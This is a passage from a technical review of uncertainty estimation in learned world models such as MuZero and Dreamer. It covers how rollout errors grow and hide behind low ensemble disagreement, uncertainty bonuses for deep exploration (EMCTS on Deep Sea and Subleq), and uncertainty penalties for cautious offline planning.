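Each saved model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage of training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on the better policies that came later, which a search would need to find. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

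Guei and colleagues later confirmed that errors grow with unrolling, using one trained model for each of five games. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded states stayed close to the real game even after unrolling from the first move. In Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, they stayed close for five steps, the length used in training, then became much less accurate. Errors were generally larger on positions from the start of training, which had become unfamiliar to the final network.

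Large errors in single states do not always ruin a search, because the search averages many values. In Go, the mean of 15 or 30 successive unrolled values was more accurate than a single one, since some were too high and others too low. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors tended to have the same sign. Pong resembles the case of strongly correlated simulations, in which extra visits do little to reduce the error of an action's mean value.

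### The policy prior as an implicit restraint

He et al. also tested how well the model supports search without the policy prior. They gave every action the same prior probability and replaced the value head with random rollouts in the model, so that the result would depend on the model itself. In Cart Pole, this search worked to some degree but did much worse than the same search with the true simulator. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

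With the learned prior restored, search played better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the improvement was smaller than with the true simulator. In Breakout, search never did better than the prior alone. These conditions were harder than in normal MuZero use because the planning horizons of 16, 128 and 32 steps went well beyond the training rollouts, whereas an ordinary search stops at a leaf and uses the value head.

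He et al. tested whether the learned prior helps by keeping the search where the model is accurate, using Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. The search's simulated paths had smaller errors with the learned prior than with a uniform one.

The PUCT formula shows how strong this restraint is. At a node with 49 visits, the exploration term adds only 0.09 to the score of an untried action with a prior of 0.01, on a scale where values run from 0 to 1. Under a uniform prior over four actions, it would add about 2.2, which guarantees a visit. But the restraint weakens as the search grows. At 5,000 visits, the term adds 1.04 to the score of the same action with a prior of 0.01, more than the whole range of values.

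This may help explain another result from Guei and colleagues. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, and they tentatively attribute the drop to accumulated errors in the unrolled values. A larger search reaches deeper states and also tries more of the actions that the prior would keep out of a small one.

### Disagreement that falls while the error grows

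The prior restrains the search without estimating any error. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger and colleagues tested whether an explicit uncertainty estimate follows the real error. They used the recurrent state-space model from Dreamer, which learns latent states by reconstructing camera images, and trained it on four simulated control tasks (Cartpole Swingup, Cheetah Run, Hopper Hop and Walker Run) with five random seeds per task. A version with discrete latent variables behaved similarly.

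Their uncertainty estimate was the disagreement among five networks that each predicted the next latent state. To measure the real error, they added a decoder that translated latent states into body positions, which had a negligible effect on Dreamer's performance. They replayed each rollout's actions in the simulator and compared the predicted positions with the true ones.

From each training run, Berger and colleagues took the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar. They generated ten rollouts of 50 steps from each. For comparison, they made a second set in which a real observation corrected the latent state before every prediction.

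| Rollouts | Error in body position | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined, from familiar starts | Grows | Stays low |
| Imagined, from unfamiliar starts | Grows | Starts high, then quickly falls to familiar levels |
| Corrected by observations, from familiar starts | Stays low | Not the focus of the comparison |
| Corrected by observations, from unfamiliar starts | Starts high, then falls | Not the focus of the comparison |

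Across 5,000 rollouts from randomly chosen starts, the imagined rollouts also systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. The corrected rollouts predicted rewards accurately.

Some of the fall in disagreement comes from how the starting states were chosen. The unfamiliar starts were selected for high disagreement, so some of the highest scores were probably high by chance and would have fallen at the next step anyway. This cannot explain the result for the familiar starts. They were selected for low disagreement, so the same effect would tend to raise their scores, but disagreement stayed low as the error grew.

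The measure of error is also demanding because the policy chose each action in response to the imagined state, but the simulator replayed those actions without correction. A small model error can therefore become a large difference in body position if the robot is close to losing its balance. A planner that observes the real state after every action would accumulate less of this error, although it would still choose each action from faulty predictions.

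### How an attractor hides the error

Berger and colleagues attribute the result to an attractor effect, in which the transition model pulls rollouts towards latent regions that are common in its training data. In their two-dimensional plots of the latent states, a rollout from an unfamiliar start joined the main flow of familiar transitions. In contrast, an ensemble that directly predicted the body state of a similar simulated robot became unstable, and disagreement among its members stayed high. Berger and colleagues describe the plots as observations rather than definitive findings.

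A one-dimensional example shows why adding up local uncertainties misses such an error. Suppose familiar states lie near 0. The real state starts at 4 and moves 1 further from 0 at each step. The model's predicted state also starts at 4, but its distance from 0 halves at each step. The local uncertainty of a step is one tenth of the predicted state's distance from 0 at the start of that step.

| Step | Real state | Model's state | Error | Local uncertainty | Sum so far |
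|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.125 | 8.9 | 0.025 | 0.775 |
| 10 | 14 | 0.004 | 14.0 | 0.001 | 0.80 |

Each local estimate describes the step from the model's state, and a step that starts near 0 is familiar, but the real state is no longer near 0. The sum of the estimates cannot exceed 0.8, while the error grows without limit. No single value of β can fix this, because the sum would have to be multiplied by 7.5 to match the error at step 1 and by 17.5 at step 10.

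Propagating a covariance matrix has the same weakness because it relies on the model's derivatives. In the example, the derivative is 0.5, so each step halves the inherited standard deviation. Following each ensemble member along its own path doesn't help either if the paths all converge to the same region, because the members will then predict similar rewards and values.

A rule that assumes the worst after the first unfamiliar transition does better on unfamiliar starts, because familiar-looking states later in the rollout cannot lower its uncertainty estimate. But disagreement stayed low throughout rollouts from familiar starts, so nothing would trigger the rule there.

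A trained agent mostly behaves well, so the regions with the most data also tend to have high rewards. When a latent rollout drifts into these regions, its predicted reward tends to be too high while ensemble disagreement is low. A planner that subtracts disagreement from predicted reward may then prefer the drifted rollout.

### Models that respond too little to actions

Disagreement can also fail at the first step. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, trained a Dreamer-type model on images of a vehicle steering around an obstacle. The data contained no collisions. It had many examples of the vehicle near the obstacle but little variety in steering there, because most other commands would have caused a crash. The model learned to respond too weakly to steering near the obstacle, so its predictions for safe and unsafe turns were similar.

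The researchers gradually changed the steering command and recorded several uncertainty scores. The average distance to the nearest training transitions never reached the alarm threshold. Ensemble disagreement rose on average, but in some cases it fell as the command moved further from the data. The ensemble members had all learned the same weak response, so they could make the same wrong prediction.

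Yu and colleagues also derived a condition under which such an error escapes detection. Let d be the distance between the new action and one in the data. The real next state changes by at least m per unit of d, the predicted one by at most L, and the score by at most K per unit of change in the prediction. If the original prediction has an error of ε₀ and its score lies γ below the alarm threshold, an error larger than E goes unnoticed whenever

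$$\frac{E+\varepsilon_0}{m-L}<d\le\frac{\gamma}{KL},$$

provided that these limits hold over that distance. With m = 2, L = 0.5, K = 1, ε₀ = 0.1 and γ = 0.3, errors above 0.5 go unnoticed for any d between 0.4 and 0.6.

Their remedy is a loss term that penalizes the model if its predictions change too little with the action in well-covered regions. They tested it with a filter that replaced a random controller's commands whenever the uncertainty score was too high. In the simulated task, the loss term raised the share of safe runs only from 38% to 44% when the score was ensemble disagreement, and from 91% to 96% when the score was based on a learned density. On a real robot, the gain for the ensemble was much larger, from 15% to 75% of 50 runs.

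### Proposals for detecting drifted rollouts

A detector can check whether a predicted transition is possible, rather than whether several networks agree. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on real pairs of successive latent states, with noise added to the second state, to predict the correction that would remove the noise. A large correction to a new prediction suggests that the predicted state could not have followed from the one before.

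In two navigation environments, the detector ranked a wrong prediction above a correct one 80% and 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. A simpler density model reached 65% and 63%. Because the detector evaluates each transition, it might flag an implausible jump towards a familiar region. But it relies on the assumption that errors leave the set of plausible states. It also does not take the action as an input, so it would not flag a state that another action could have produced. Yu and colleagues found this kind of error near the obstacle. Adding the action as an input did not improve the detector's accuracy.

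Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, are more optimistic. They trained a model with 350 million parameters, similar to the latest version of Dreamer, on 200 control tasks. They then computed three signals:

- how much a predicted latent state changes after decoding it to an image and encoding it again
- how much the prediction shifts during the last stages of generating it
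- how much predictions vary across random seeds.

All three tracked the real error across 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. Errors were concentrated where the training data were sparse.

This is evidence against the view that latent uncertainty signals are generally uninformative. However, the comparison pooled sequences from all 200 tasks, so some of the relationship may reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. The comparison also does not show that a signal keeps rising as a single rollout drifts. A rollout that settles in a familiar but wrong region might still decode and encode with little error.

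Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, address the accumulation of uncertainty directly. Their method, LucidWM, applies to models whose latent states consist of discrete variables. It reads the outputs of the transition head as amounts of evidence for each possible outcome. If S is the total evidence and W a constant, usually 2, the uncertainty of a transition, which they call doubt, is

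$$u=\frac{W}{W+S}.$$

With W = 2, eight units of evidence give a doubt of 0.2, and 198 units give 0.01. An extra loss term pushes the evidence towards zero everywhere, so the evidence should stay high only for transitions in the data.

LucidWM converts each step's doubt into a trust value between 0 and 1 and multiplies these values along the rollout. Suppose the doubt is 0.01, the minimum, at every step except the third and fourth, where it is 0.40. The product is 1 for the first two steps, 0.61 at the third and 0.37 from the fourth onwards, and later familiar steps cannot raise it. Wen and colleagues also analysed passing doubt forward through the latent state. In a trained model, less than 1% of a step's doubt typically carried over to the next, so the doubt at step 15 was the same as at step 1.

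They also tested how LucidWM's doubt score and eleven other uncertainty measures, including latent disagreement, changed when random actions replaced the real ones in a rollout. The table shows each measure's score under random actions divided by its score under the real ones, so 1 means no change. OC-STORM is a transformer-based latent model.

| Model and task | LucidWM's doubt | Disagreement of five latent predictors |
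|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, Walker | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| DreamerV3, Cheetah | 2.33 | 1.04 |
| DreamerV3, Pendulum | 1.33 | 0.91 |
| OC-STORM, Walker | 5.62 | 4.18 |
| OC-STORM, Cheetah | 4.30 | 2.18 |
| OC-STORM, Pendulum | 2.29 | 0.86 |

Disagreement barely responded in DreamerV3, which fits the results of *Biased Dreams*. In OC-STORM, it responded strongly on two of the three tasks, so its usefulness depends on the model and the task.

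An estimate can respond to random actions without tracking prediction error, so Wen and colleagues also ranked imagined steps by trust and discarded the least trusted fifth. In Cheetah, this removed 32% of the prediction error, compared with 19% when they ranked steps by the uncertainty of a single transition. But discarding the deepest steps worked about as well. Trust had an advantage only when they compared steps at the same depth, where it removed up to 23% of the error. A new uncertainty estimate should therefore have to outperform a simple rule based on depth.

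LucidWM does not measure the size of the error either. In one training run, the one-step prediction error fell to about a twenty-fifth of its starting value, while the doubt only halved. Accumulated trust also stops changing once a rollout reaches a familiar region, even if the error keeps growing. In the example, trust stays at 0.37 whether the real state is close to the imagined one or far from it.

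### How far this carries over to MuZero

None of these studies measured both the real error and an uncertainty estimate along MuZero rollouts. He et al. and Guei et al. measured errors but did not estimate uncertainty. Filos et al. measured the spread of value estimates in a MuZero-type model but did not compare it with the errors of individual states. Berger et al. measured both in Dreamer-type models and left other types to future work.

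Their training losses are one reason to expect Dreamer and MuZero to differ. Dreamer's transition model learns to predict one step ahead from a latent state corrected by real observations. MuZero is also trained on predictions after several unrolled steps, so its loss penalizes drift that affects rewards, values or policies within that range. Berger and colleagues suspect the attractor comes from training Dreamer's latent states variationally, which the original MuZero does not do. Guei and colleagues found that states after illegal moves in Gomoku decoded to blurry boards, which suggests the states had not settled on familiar positions. However, their agent was trained with an additional decoder loss, and the blur could also come from averaging several possible boards.

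MuZero's loss could make the problem worse because it does not prevent an unfamiliar situation from sharing a latent state with a familiar one, especially beyond the few steps used in training. Value estimates can also be wrong for reasons that transition uncertainty would not reveal. Voelcker and colleagues showed that in a stochastic environment, MuZero's loss is not guaranteed to recover the correct values even with a perfect model.

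MuZero's rollouts are shorter than the 50 steps in *Biased Dreams*, but they can be longer than the rollouts it trains on. Guei and colleagues trained their models on five-step rollouts and report an average tree depth of about 15 in searches with 50 simulations for Pong and 400 for Go. Disagreement in the Dreamer-type models fell quickly after an unfamiliar start, so 15 steps could be enough for a similar failure.

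Tree search restarts from a real observation before each move, which stops the error from accumulating across moves. Within a search, averaging can cancel some of the errors, and the policy prior keeps small searches close to familiar actions. But the search also favours branches with high predicted values, so it would be drawn to a region where rewards are overestimated and the estimated uncertainty is low.

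The implicit value ensemble might detect some of these cases. If the value head's direct estimate at the root is 2 and a rollout with no rewards drifts to a familiar region valued at 8, the estimates differ even though every later transition looks familiar. The ensemble would miss the error if training on the search's own values had already moved the value head's root estimate to 8.

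## Adding an uncertainty bonus to explore

An agent that explores can work with rough uncertainty estimates, because acting on them produces the data that correct them. It adds an uncertainty bonus to each action's value, so the search favours actions that may be better than the model predicts. Plain MuZero instead explores randomly, by adding noise to the policy prior at the root and sampling its move from the visit counts. Random exploration rarely produces a long run of unusual actions. If only one of two actions is right at each of 40 steps, random choices succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Deep exploration means planning a route to an uncertain state many steps away and then following it.

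### The selection rule

To make EMCTS explore, Oren and colleagues set β to a positive value, so the selection rule replaces the mean value Q with Q + βD, where D is the backed-up standard deviation. The search then tends to visit root actions that lead to valuable or uncertain states more often, and in the Deep Sea experiments below, the exploring agent takes the most visited action.

The bonus must apply inside the tree as well as at the root. If the agent added it only when choosing its real move, the simulations would still follow the branches with the highest predicted values, and D would mostly reflect those branches. In the earlier example with continuations X and Y, D was 0.22 with β = 0 and 0.82 with β = 1.

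In two-player games, the bonus should apply only to the agent's own moves. An opponent who is trying to win has no reason to help the agent explore, so a search that gave both sides a bonus would model the opponent incorrectly. *Exploration When Everything Looks New* (Vadocz, 2024) restricted the bonus in this way when applying EMCTS to the board game Tak.

### A separate prior for exploration

MuZero's policy prior comes from past searches for high value, so it gives little probability to actions that the agent has neglected. This can disable the bonus, because the search computes an action's D only after expanding that action. In the earlier example, an untried action with a prior of 0.01 has an exploration term of only 0.09 after 49 visits to its parent. If untried actions start from a value of 0 and a familiar action has a rescaled value of 0.5, a search of 50 simulations will never try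 the untried action, however large its bonus would have been.

For the Subleq programming tasks, Oren and colleagues trained a second policy head for exploration. Its target is a softmax over the optimistic values at the root, so it learns to suggest actions that are promising or uncertain. Exploitation still uses the ordinary prior. On Deep Sea, which has only two actions, they gave both actions equal probability in exploring episodes and trained no second head. They also turned off the random noise at the root, since a single wrong move can ruin the only good route. With a 5% chance of a wrong move at each step, an agent would complete a 40-step route 13% of the time.

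When there are many actions, a uniform prior spreads the simulations so widely that the search can't go deep. Vadocz chose Sequential Halving at the root as a compromise. It samples a set of actions, then repeatedly gives each remaining action the same number of simulations and discards the worse half until one is left. He sampled more actions than usual so that the search could move further from the prior.

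### Exploring and exploiting episodes

The agent also needs episodes in which it only tries to maximize reward. On Deep Sea, Oren and colleagues ran two episodes in parallel, one with the bonus and one without. In his thesis, Oren alternated between the two types, switching after each tenth of the training budget.

Without the exploiting episodes, the agent has no reliable estimate of how good its current policy is, so it may not recognise a better one when it finds it. In the Mountain Car task, a car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out of a valley. The standard reward is −1 per step, the fastest route takes about 90 steps, and an episode ends after 200. An untrained value head may predict a return near 0, which makes an exploring episode that reaches the goal and scores −90 look like a failure. Exploiting episodes would teach the agent that its current policy scores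 −200, so −90 would register as a large improvement.

These episodes slowed early learning in Oren's Mountain Car experiments, since exploiting is of little use before the agent has found the goal. The agent that alternated between exploring and exploiting had the most stable learning and the best final policy, but the advantage was slight and each variant had only five seeds.

### Training targets without the bonus

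The bonus should influence which data the agent collects but not what the ordinary value and policy heads learn. Suppose a state's true value is 0 and its bonus is 1. If the bonus enters the value target, the value head learns that the state is worth 1. The next exploring search then adds βD to that inflated value, counting the novelty twice, and exploiting episodes also favor the state. The error can persist after the state is no longer novel, until the value head has learned from newer targets.

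Even if the bonus is left out, the actions it caused still affect what the value head learns. Oren gives the example of a hallway with two doors. The agent knows that the right door yields +1 but hasn't yet discovered that the left door yields −1. If it explores the left door and training then samples both outcomes equally often, the value head learns that the hallway is worth 0, although an agent that picks the better door would earn 1.

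One remedy is to run a second search with β = 0 at each step of an exploring episode and take the policy target and the value at the end of the reward sequence from it. This doubles the search computation during exploration. Oren and colleagues relied on Reanalyze, which searches stored states again with the newest network. These searches select actions using the ordinary prior and plain Q, but still back up D, which can supply targets for the value-uncertainty head.

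The rewards between the stored state and the end of the sequence still come from the exploring actions. Oren therefore proposed that the target in exploring episodes be the larger of the usual sum of observed rewards plus a later value and the value from a search with β = 0 at the stored state. Successful exploration then raises the value, but failed exploration doesn't lower it. The rule suits deterministic tasks like his, but in a random environment it would overestimate values. If a state pays +1 or −1 with equal probability and the search correctly values it at 0, the larger of the two targets averages 0.5.

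His ablations support only part of this design. He ran them on Mountain Car and Slide, a task where the agent climbs one position at a time and drops ten positions whenever it tries to climb down.

| Choice in exploring episodes | Result |
|---|---|
| Value from the search alone | Harmful in Mountain Car, where the agent did not learn to reach the goal |
| Observed rewards plus a later value | Worked in Slide with slightly less stability; clearly worse than the larger-of-two rule in Mountain Car |
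| Larger of the two value targets | Best overall |
| Policy target from the search without the bonus | Slower learning in both tasks |
| Policy target from the search with the bonus | About as good as choosing between the two |
| Second search at each step | Slightly slower in Slide; more stable in Mountain Car |

The policy results go against the simple advice to keep exploration out of every target. A search with β = 0 may still undervalue a route that the exploring search has just found, so training the policy head on its visit counts can make the policy avoid that route. Both tasks have a single goal and no misleading rewards, and Oren tuned the bonus so that exploitation would dominate once the agent had found the goal. Imitating the exploring search would probably do more harm in a task with many options that look good but are poor.

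### Setting β under value normalisation

A useful bonus is large enough to outweigh the known penalty for reaching an unvisited state, but small enough to stop determining the agent's choice after a few visits. With the count formula from earlier and ε = 0.5, the local standard deviation is 1.41 before the first visit and 0.31 after ten. If the best known return is 1, an agent with β = 1 prefers the unvisited action at first but soon switches back to the best known one. With β = 10, the bonus from local uncertainty alone stays above 1 until the agent has tried the action about 100 times.

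A value of β is meaningful only for a particular uncertainty estimator. On Deep Sea, Oren and colleagues tuned β separately for each model and chose 10 with the exact simulator, 1 with MuZero's latent model, and 10 with the reconstruction model. They also multiplied the RND error by 1.0 with the exact simulator and by 0.001 with the reconstruction model. For an ensemble whose variance had no natural scale, Oren searched for β between 10 and 100 million.

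MuZero's value normalisation divides both Q and D by a range that can be tiny when rewards are sparse, so D can outweigh the exploration term. Suppose action A has Q = 0 and D = 0.5, action B has Q = 0.01 and D = 0.02, and β = 1. If the range comes from Q alone, it is 0.01, and the scores are 50 for A and 3 for B. With equal priors, the exploration term adds at most about 4.4 to an action's score after 50 visits to the parent node, so the search never returns to B. Once the agent finds a reward of 1, the range may grow a hundredfold, which would reduce D's weight relative to the exploration term by the same factor.

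A builder can avoid these jumps by computing the range from Q + βD instead. The two scores then become 1 and 0, and B receives three or four of the 50 visits. Either kind of normalisation divides Q and βD by the same number, so it preserves the balance between them but changes how heavily their sum weighs against the prior and the visit counts. The problem was milder in the Subleq experiments because all values and uncertainties were at most 1. The agents also used different β values, from 0 to 1, across parallel episodes, which made the result less dependent on one setting.

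### Results on Deep Sea

Deep Sea is a square grid in which the agent starts at the top left and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. The only large reward is at the bottom right, so the agent has to go right every time to reach it. Each step along that route carries a small penalty, which discourages an agent that has not yet found the reward. The effect of each action also varies at random from cell to cell, so the agent can't learn a general rule such as "always choose the second action".

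Oren and colleagues compared EMCTS with an agent that used the same uncertainty estimators but searched without them. After an ordinary search, this agent chose the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a)+\beta\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\gamma^2u(s')},$$

where u is the value-uncertainty head's estimate for the next state. The comparison therefore tests whether spreading uncertainty through the tree improves on a single prediction at the root. The table covers the 40-by-40 grid. The step counts are means and standard deviations over the seeds that found the goal.

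| Model and source of local novelty | Agent | Steps to the first goal | Seeds that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator, RND | EMCTS | 10,539 ± 9,006 | 94% of 35 |
| | Uncertainty at the root only | 22,801 ± 7,514 | 91% of 35 |
| | Plain AlphaZero | – | 0% of 20 |
| MuZero latent model, true visit counts | EMCTS | 14,339 ± 6,845 | 100% of 23 |
| | Uncertainty at the root only | 29,945 ± 8,113 | 57% of 21 |
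| | Plain MuZero | – | 0% of 20 |
| Reconstruction model, RND | EMCTS | 15,241 ± 3,236 | 95% of 20 |
| | Uncertainty at the root only | 22,497 ± 6,645 | 85% of 20 |
| | Plain MuZero | – | 0% of 20 |

With MuZero's latent model, EMCTS needed about 360 episodes of 40 steps to find a route that random play would find once in a trillion episodes. The root-only agent took twice as long when it succeeded, and that figure understates its search time because it omits the nine seeds that failed. If each of them had found the goal at the end of the 35,000-step budget, the mean would have been about 32,100 steps.

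EMCTS has an advantage with all three models, which makes the result more credible than a single comparison would. But the rows don't show how much worse a learned model performs than an exact one, because the novelty source, β and the training budget also differ between them. The runs with the other two models had 45,000 steps.

With the reconstruction model, EMCTS reached the goal much earlier than the other agents, although it did not discover new states much faster. Oren and colleagues suggest that its more reliable uncertainty estimates led it to choose the right direction more times in a row. This is plausible for Deep Sea, where a long consistent route matters more than the number of cells visited, but they did not test it separately.

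On grids of up to 50 by 50, the number of steps that EMCTS needed grew more slowly than exponentially, as did the number for Bootstrapped DQN, an older method that explores with an ensemble of value functions and no search. Plain AlphaZero solved only the smallest grid, in one seed, and only because its initial random data happened to include the goal. Oren and colleagues also varied β on a 30-by-30 grid and found that the agent still learned the best policy at very large values. However, each point is based on only three seeds, and a large β does little harm in Deep Sea because a grid of that size has only 465 reachable cells, few enough for an agent to explore them all.

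In a variant with random rewards on a 50-by-50 grid, the goal gives an average reward of 1 and the opposite corner gives 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The worse corner has the higher observed average 24% of the time after one visit to each, and about 1% of the time after ten visits to each, so the agent has to return to places it has already seen. EMCTS with an exact simulator solved the task over ten seeds and needed less data than the root-only agent. This was a useful test because RND does not respond to noise in the rewards, so its bonus might have disappeared too soon.

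### Where the novelty signal came from

The MuZero result depends on access to the true environment model, which a deployed agent would lack. Oren and colleagues measured local novelty from visit counts in that model, so a wrong latent state could not make an unvisited cell appear visited.

The only uncertainty estimated from latent states was about value beyond the leaf. Even that estimate drew on the true counts, because the value-uncertainty head learned from targets built from those counts. The head's loss also trained the representation and dynamics functions, encouraging the latent states to preserve differences between novel and familiar regions. MuZero's usual losses do not encourage this.

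The experiment is good evidence that propagation speeds up exploration when the local novelty signal is reliable, but not that an agent can get a reliable signal from MuZero's latent states. The reconstruction agent comes closer to a practical system, since it computed RND on its model's predictions and found the goal in 95% of seeds. But its model learned to predict the real state of the grid, which makes novelty much easier to recognise than in a value-equivalent model.

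Oren's thesis provides some evidence for a MuZero-style model without the simulator. One agent used the disagreement among five reward and value predictors, each with a randomised prior. It learned to reach the goal in Slide and Mountain Car over ten seeds, while plain MuZero failed in both. In unfamiliar regions the networks' predictions tended towards 0, so their variance shrank where it should have grown. Oren therefore measured disagreement by summing the differences between the networks' output probabilities, which gave a signal with an arbitrary scale.

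The ensemble was also less robust than true visit counts. With the reward changed to −1 per step, both agents still learned Mountain Car, but only the agent with true visit counts learned Slide reliably. The state in both tasks is only one or two numbers, so these results provide little evidence about tasks with images or board positions.

### Writing programs in Subleq

The Subleq tasks test EMCTS on a search problem closer to practical use. Subleq is a programming language with one instruction, which subtracts one memory value from another and jumps to a given address if the result is zero or negative. The agent writes a program one number at a time, choosing each from 16 possible values. Programs have at most ten numbers in the main setting. The reward is 1 if the program passes every test case and 0 otherwise.

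In the easier task, the program must output the negative of each positive input. A solution needs only two numbers, so there are 256 combinations to try. In the harder task, the program must output each input unchanged. Since the only operation is subtraction, it has to negate the input twice and clear its temporary memory before the next input. The shortest known solution has six numbers, so there are about 16.8 million combinations.

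Oren and colleagues ran 15 seeds of plain AlphaZero and two EMCTS agents, with 32 simulations per move. Both EMCTS agents solved the harder task with far less data than AlphaZero. The slower one hashed the complete state, while the faster one hashed only inputs and outputs and so treated the many different programs that do nothing useful as one familiar case.

All the Subleq agents had the exact rules of the language, so errors from a learned latent model did not affect the results. The experiment supports using uncertainty about value to guide a search with a known simulator.

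### When new states are not useful states

Oren and colleagues found no clear benefit from the bonus on MinAtar, where EMCTS and plain AlphaZero performed similarly over ten seeds. They used a count that treats every distinct state as new and left β at 1, without tuning either for these games. The result suggests that a poorly chosen bonus doesn't necessarily ruin an agent's performance, but it gives no reason to add one where ordinary exploration already finds rewards.

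The Tak experiments suggest that novelty can be a poor guide for exploration. Vadocz compared a hash that treats every position as different with one that groups similar positions. With either hash, EMCTS visited a larger share of unique positions than an agent without the bonus, and the share rose with β. But the agents barely differed in playing strength, and the agent with the higher β, 0.5, may have been slightly weaker. The comparisons used only one to three seeds per agent, so they could have missed a modest gain or loss.

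After a few moves in Tak, almost every position is new, so an exact count gives every direction nearly the same bonus and no longer guides the search. Self-play also supplies wins without special exploration, because the opponent is a copy of the agent. Vadocz tried RND first, but its error fell at about the same rate for positions inside and outside the training data. Changing the networks and rescaling the inputs did not fix this.

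### Why overestimates do less harm than underestimates

If an exploring agent overestimates its uncertainty about a state, it can visit that state and train on the new experience, which lowers the estimate. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a class of bonuses based on information gain converges to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the environment's dynamics and rewards. The proof covers ideal epistemic measures, so ensembles and other practical approximations may not behave as well.

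Overestimating uncertainty wastes experience, and the waste can grow quickly. Suppose a known action is worth 1 and another is worth 0.5, with a bonus of 1/√n after n visits. The bonus stops making up the difference after about four visits. If the uncertainty estimate is three times too high, this takes 36 visits. That may be acceptable in a simulated grid, but a physical agent may not survive 36 visits to the edge of a cliff.

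Underestimates don't correct themselves the way overestimates do. If an untried action is worth 2 but the model predicts 0.5 with a bonus of 0.2, the agent will keep choosing the known action worth 1. It will collect data only on that action, so it won't discover the mistake. Latent rollouts that drift into familiar regions are therefore a problem for exploration too, because they can make the bonus too small in the places most worth visiting.

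Self-correction also requires a bonus that falls with experience. If the uncertainty estimate includes aleatoric uncertainty, the bonus for playing a slot machine can last forever. In a game like Tak, the bonus for one position does fall, but the agent can always find another position that is just as new.

### Later methods

Dam and colleagues later offered two selection rules for their tree of normal distributions. One is optimistic, like the rule above. The other is Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from each action's distribution and picks the action with the highest draw, so an uncertain action can be chosen without a fixed bonus. They prove that the search converges on the optimal policy as its visits increase, and it did better than established methods in several random and partly hidden environments. However, more search doesn't correct the errors of a model trained on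 too little data.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) runs the tree search in the environment itself. Its method, Go-With-Uncertainty, uses epistemic uncertainty to guide the search, and a policy then learns from the successful trajectories. Like EMCTS, the method keeps the uncertainty signal out of the reward that trains the final policy. On hard-exploration benchmarks, it found high-reward trajectories with about a tenth of the interactions that standard methods with novelty rewards needed. However, it requires resetting the environment to earlier states, which many real systems can't do on demand.

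In language-model reasoning, *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of a model that scores partial solutions. The method runs that model several times with random parts of the network switched off, then decides whether to score a solution again or expand new ones. The extra runs give a steadier average score, but they add no training data, so they can't correct an error that all the runs share. Exploration in the environment differs because each real visit brings new evidence.

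Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, use value uncertainty to moderate learning instead of rewarding it. Their update multiplies each action's estimated advantage over the current policy by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2},$$

where σ is the uncertainty of that advantage and τ is the typical size of true advantages. If the two are equal, the advantage counts for half. The rule improved aggregate performance in experiments that included an AlphaZero-type agent on chess and 9-by-9 Go. It could complement an exploration bonus, with one search seeking uncertain actions to collect data and the policy update discounting their estimated advantages until the data arrive.

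## Subtracting an uncertainty penalty to act cautiously

An agent that can't test its value estimates before relying on them can subtract the same standard deviation instead of adding it. In offline reinforcement learning, for example, an agent learns from a fixed data set, such as the logs of an existing controller, and gathers no new data before acting. With a negative β, the score Q + βD falls as uncertainty rises, so the planner prefers actions whose values its data support.

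Suppose action A has a value of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and action B has a value of 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.7. An ordinary planner picks B. With β = −1, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.7, so the planner picks A. The choice flips at β = −0.8, where both actions score 0.84.

The penalty works only if the estimate of B's uncertainty is roughly right. If the estimated standard deviation is 0.2 instead of 0.7, B scores 1.2 and the planner picks it. A much smaller error has the same effect, since the planner picks B whenever the estimate is below 0.6.

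### Why caution is less forgiving than exploration

This mistake would do little harm to an exploring agent. With β = 1, A scores 1.2, and B scores 2.1 with the correct standard deviation or 1.6 with the wrong one, so the agent tries B either way and trains on the result. If B is worth only 0.5, its estimated value soon falls. *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (Feng, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) describes this correction as a self-calibration mechanism, which an agent loses when it can't collect new data.

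A cautious agent with a fixed data set gives B a score of 1.2, picks it, receives 0.5, and makes the same choice the next time. Overestimated uncertainty also goes uncorrected, but the resulting loss is limited. If B is really worth 1.4, an agent that always picks A loses 0.4 each time. Underestimated uncertainty can lead the agent to choose an action that is far worse than anything in the data.

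The statistical argument for a penalty is also weaker than the one for a bonus. For one fixed policy, known transitions and unbiased reward estimates, the probability that the learned value exceeds the true value by more than c standard deviations is at most 1/(1 + c²), by the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. This bound is 50% for c = 1 and 10% for c = 3. The proof for exploration needs a bound only for the optimal policy, which the environment determines. A cautious planner needs a bound for whichever policy the search selects, and the search favors policies whose estimated values are high.

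Search favours branches whose uncertainty is underestimated, such as latent rollouts affected by the attractor effect. A cautious builder should therefore prefer the backup rule that adds standard deviations along a path, because it gives the larger estimate.

### Where to apply the penalty

The builder can subtract the penalty inside the tree, only at the root, or in the targets that train the value head.

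The selection rule uses Q + βD at every node in the tree, so the search evaluates each root action as if the agent will also be cautious later. For example, a root action might lead to a safe continuation with a value of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and a risky one with a value of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0. A search with β = −1 might send 95 of 100 simulations to the safe continuation. The root action would then have a mean value of 1.025 and a mean standard deviation of 0.145, for a score of 1.025 − 0.145 = 0.88.

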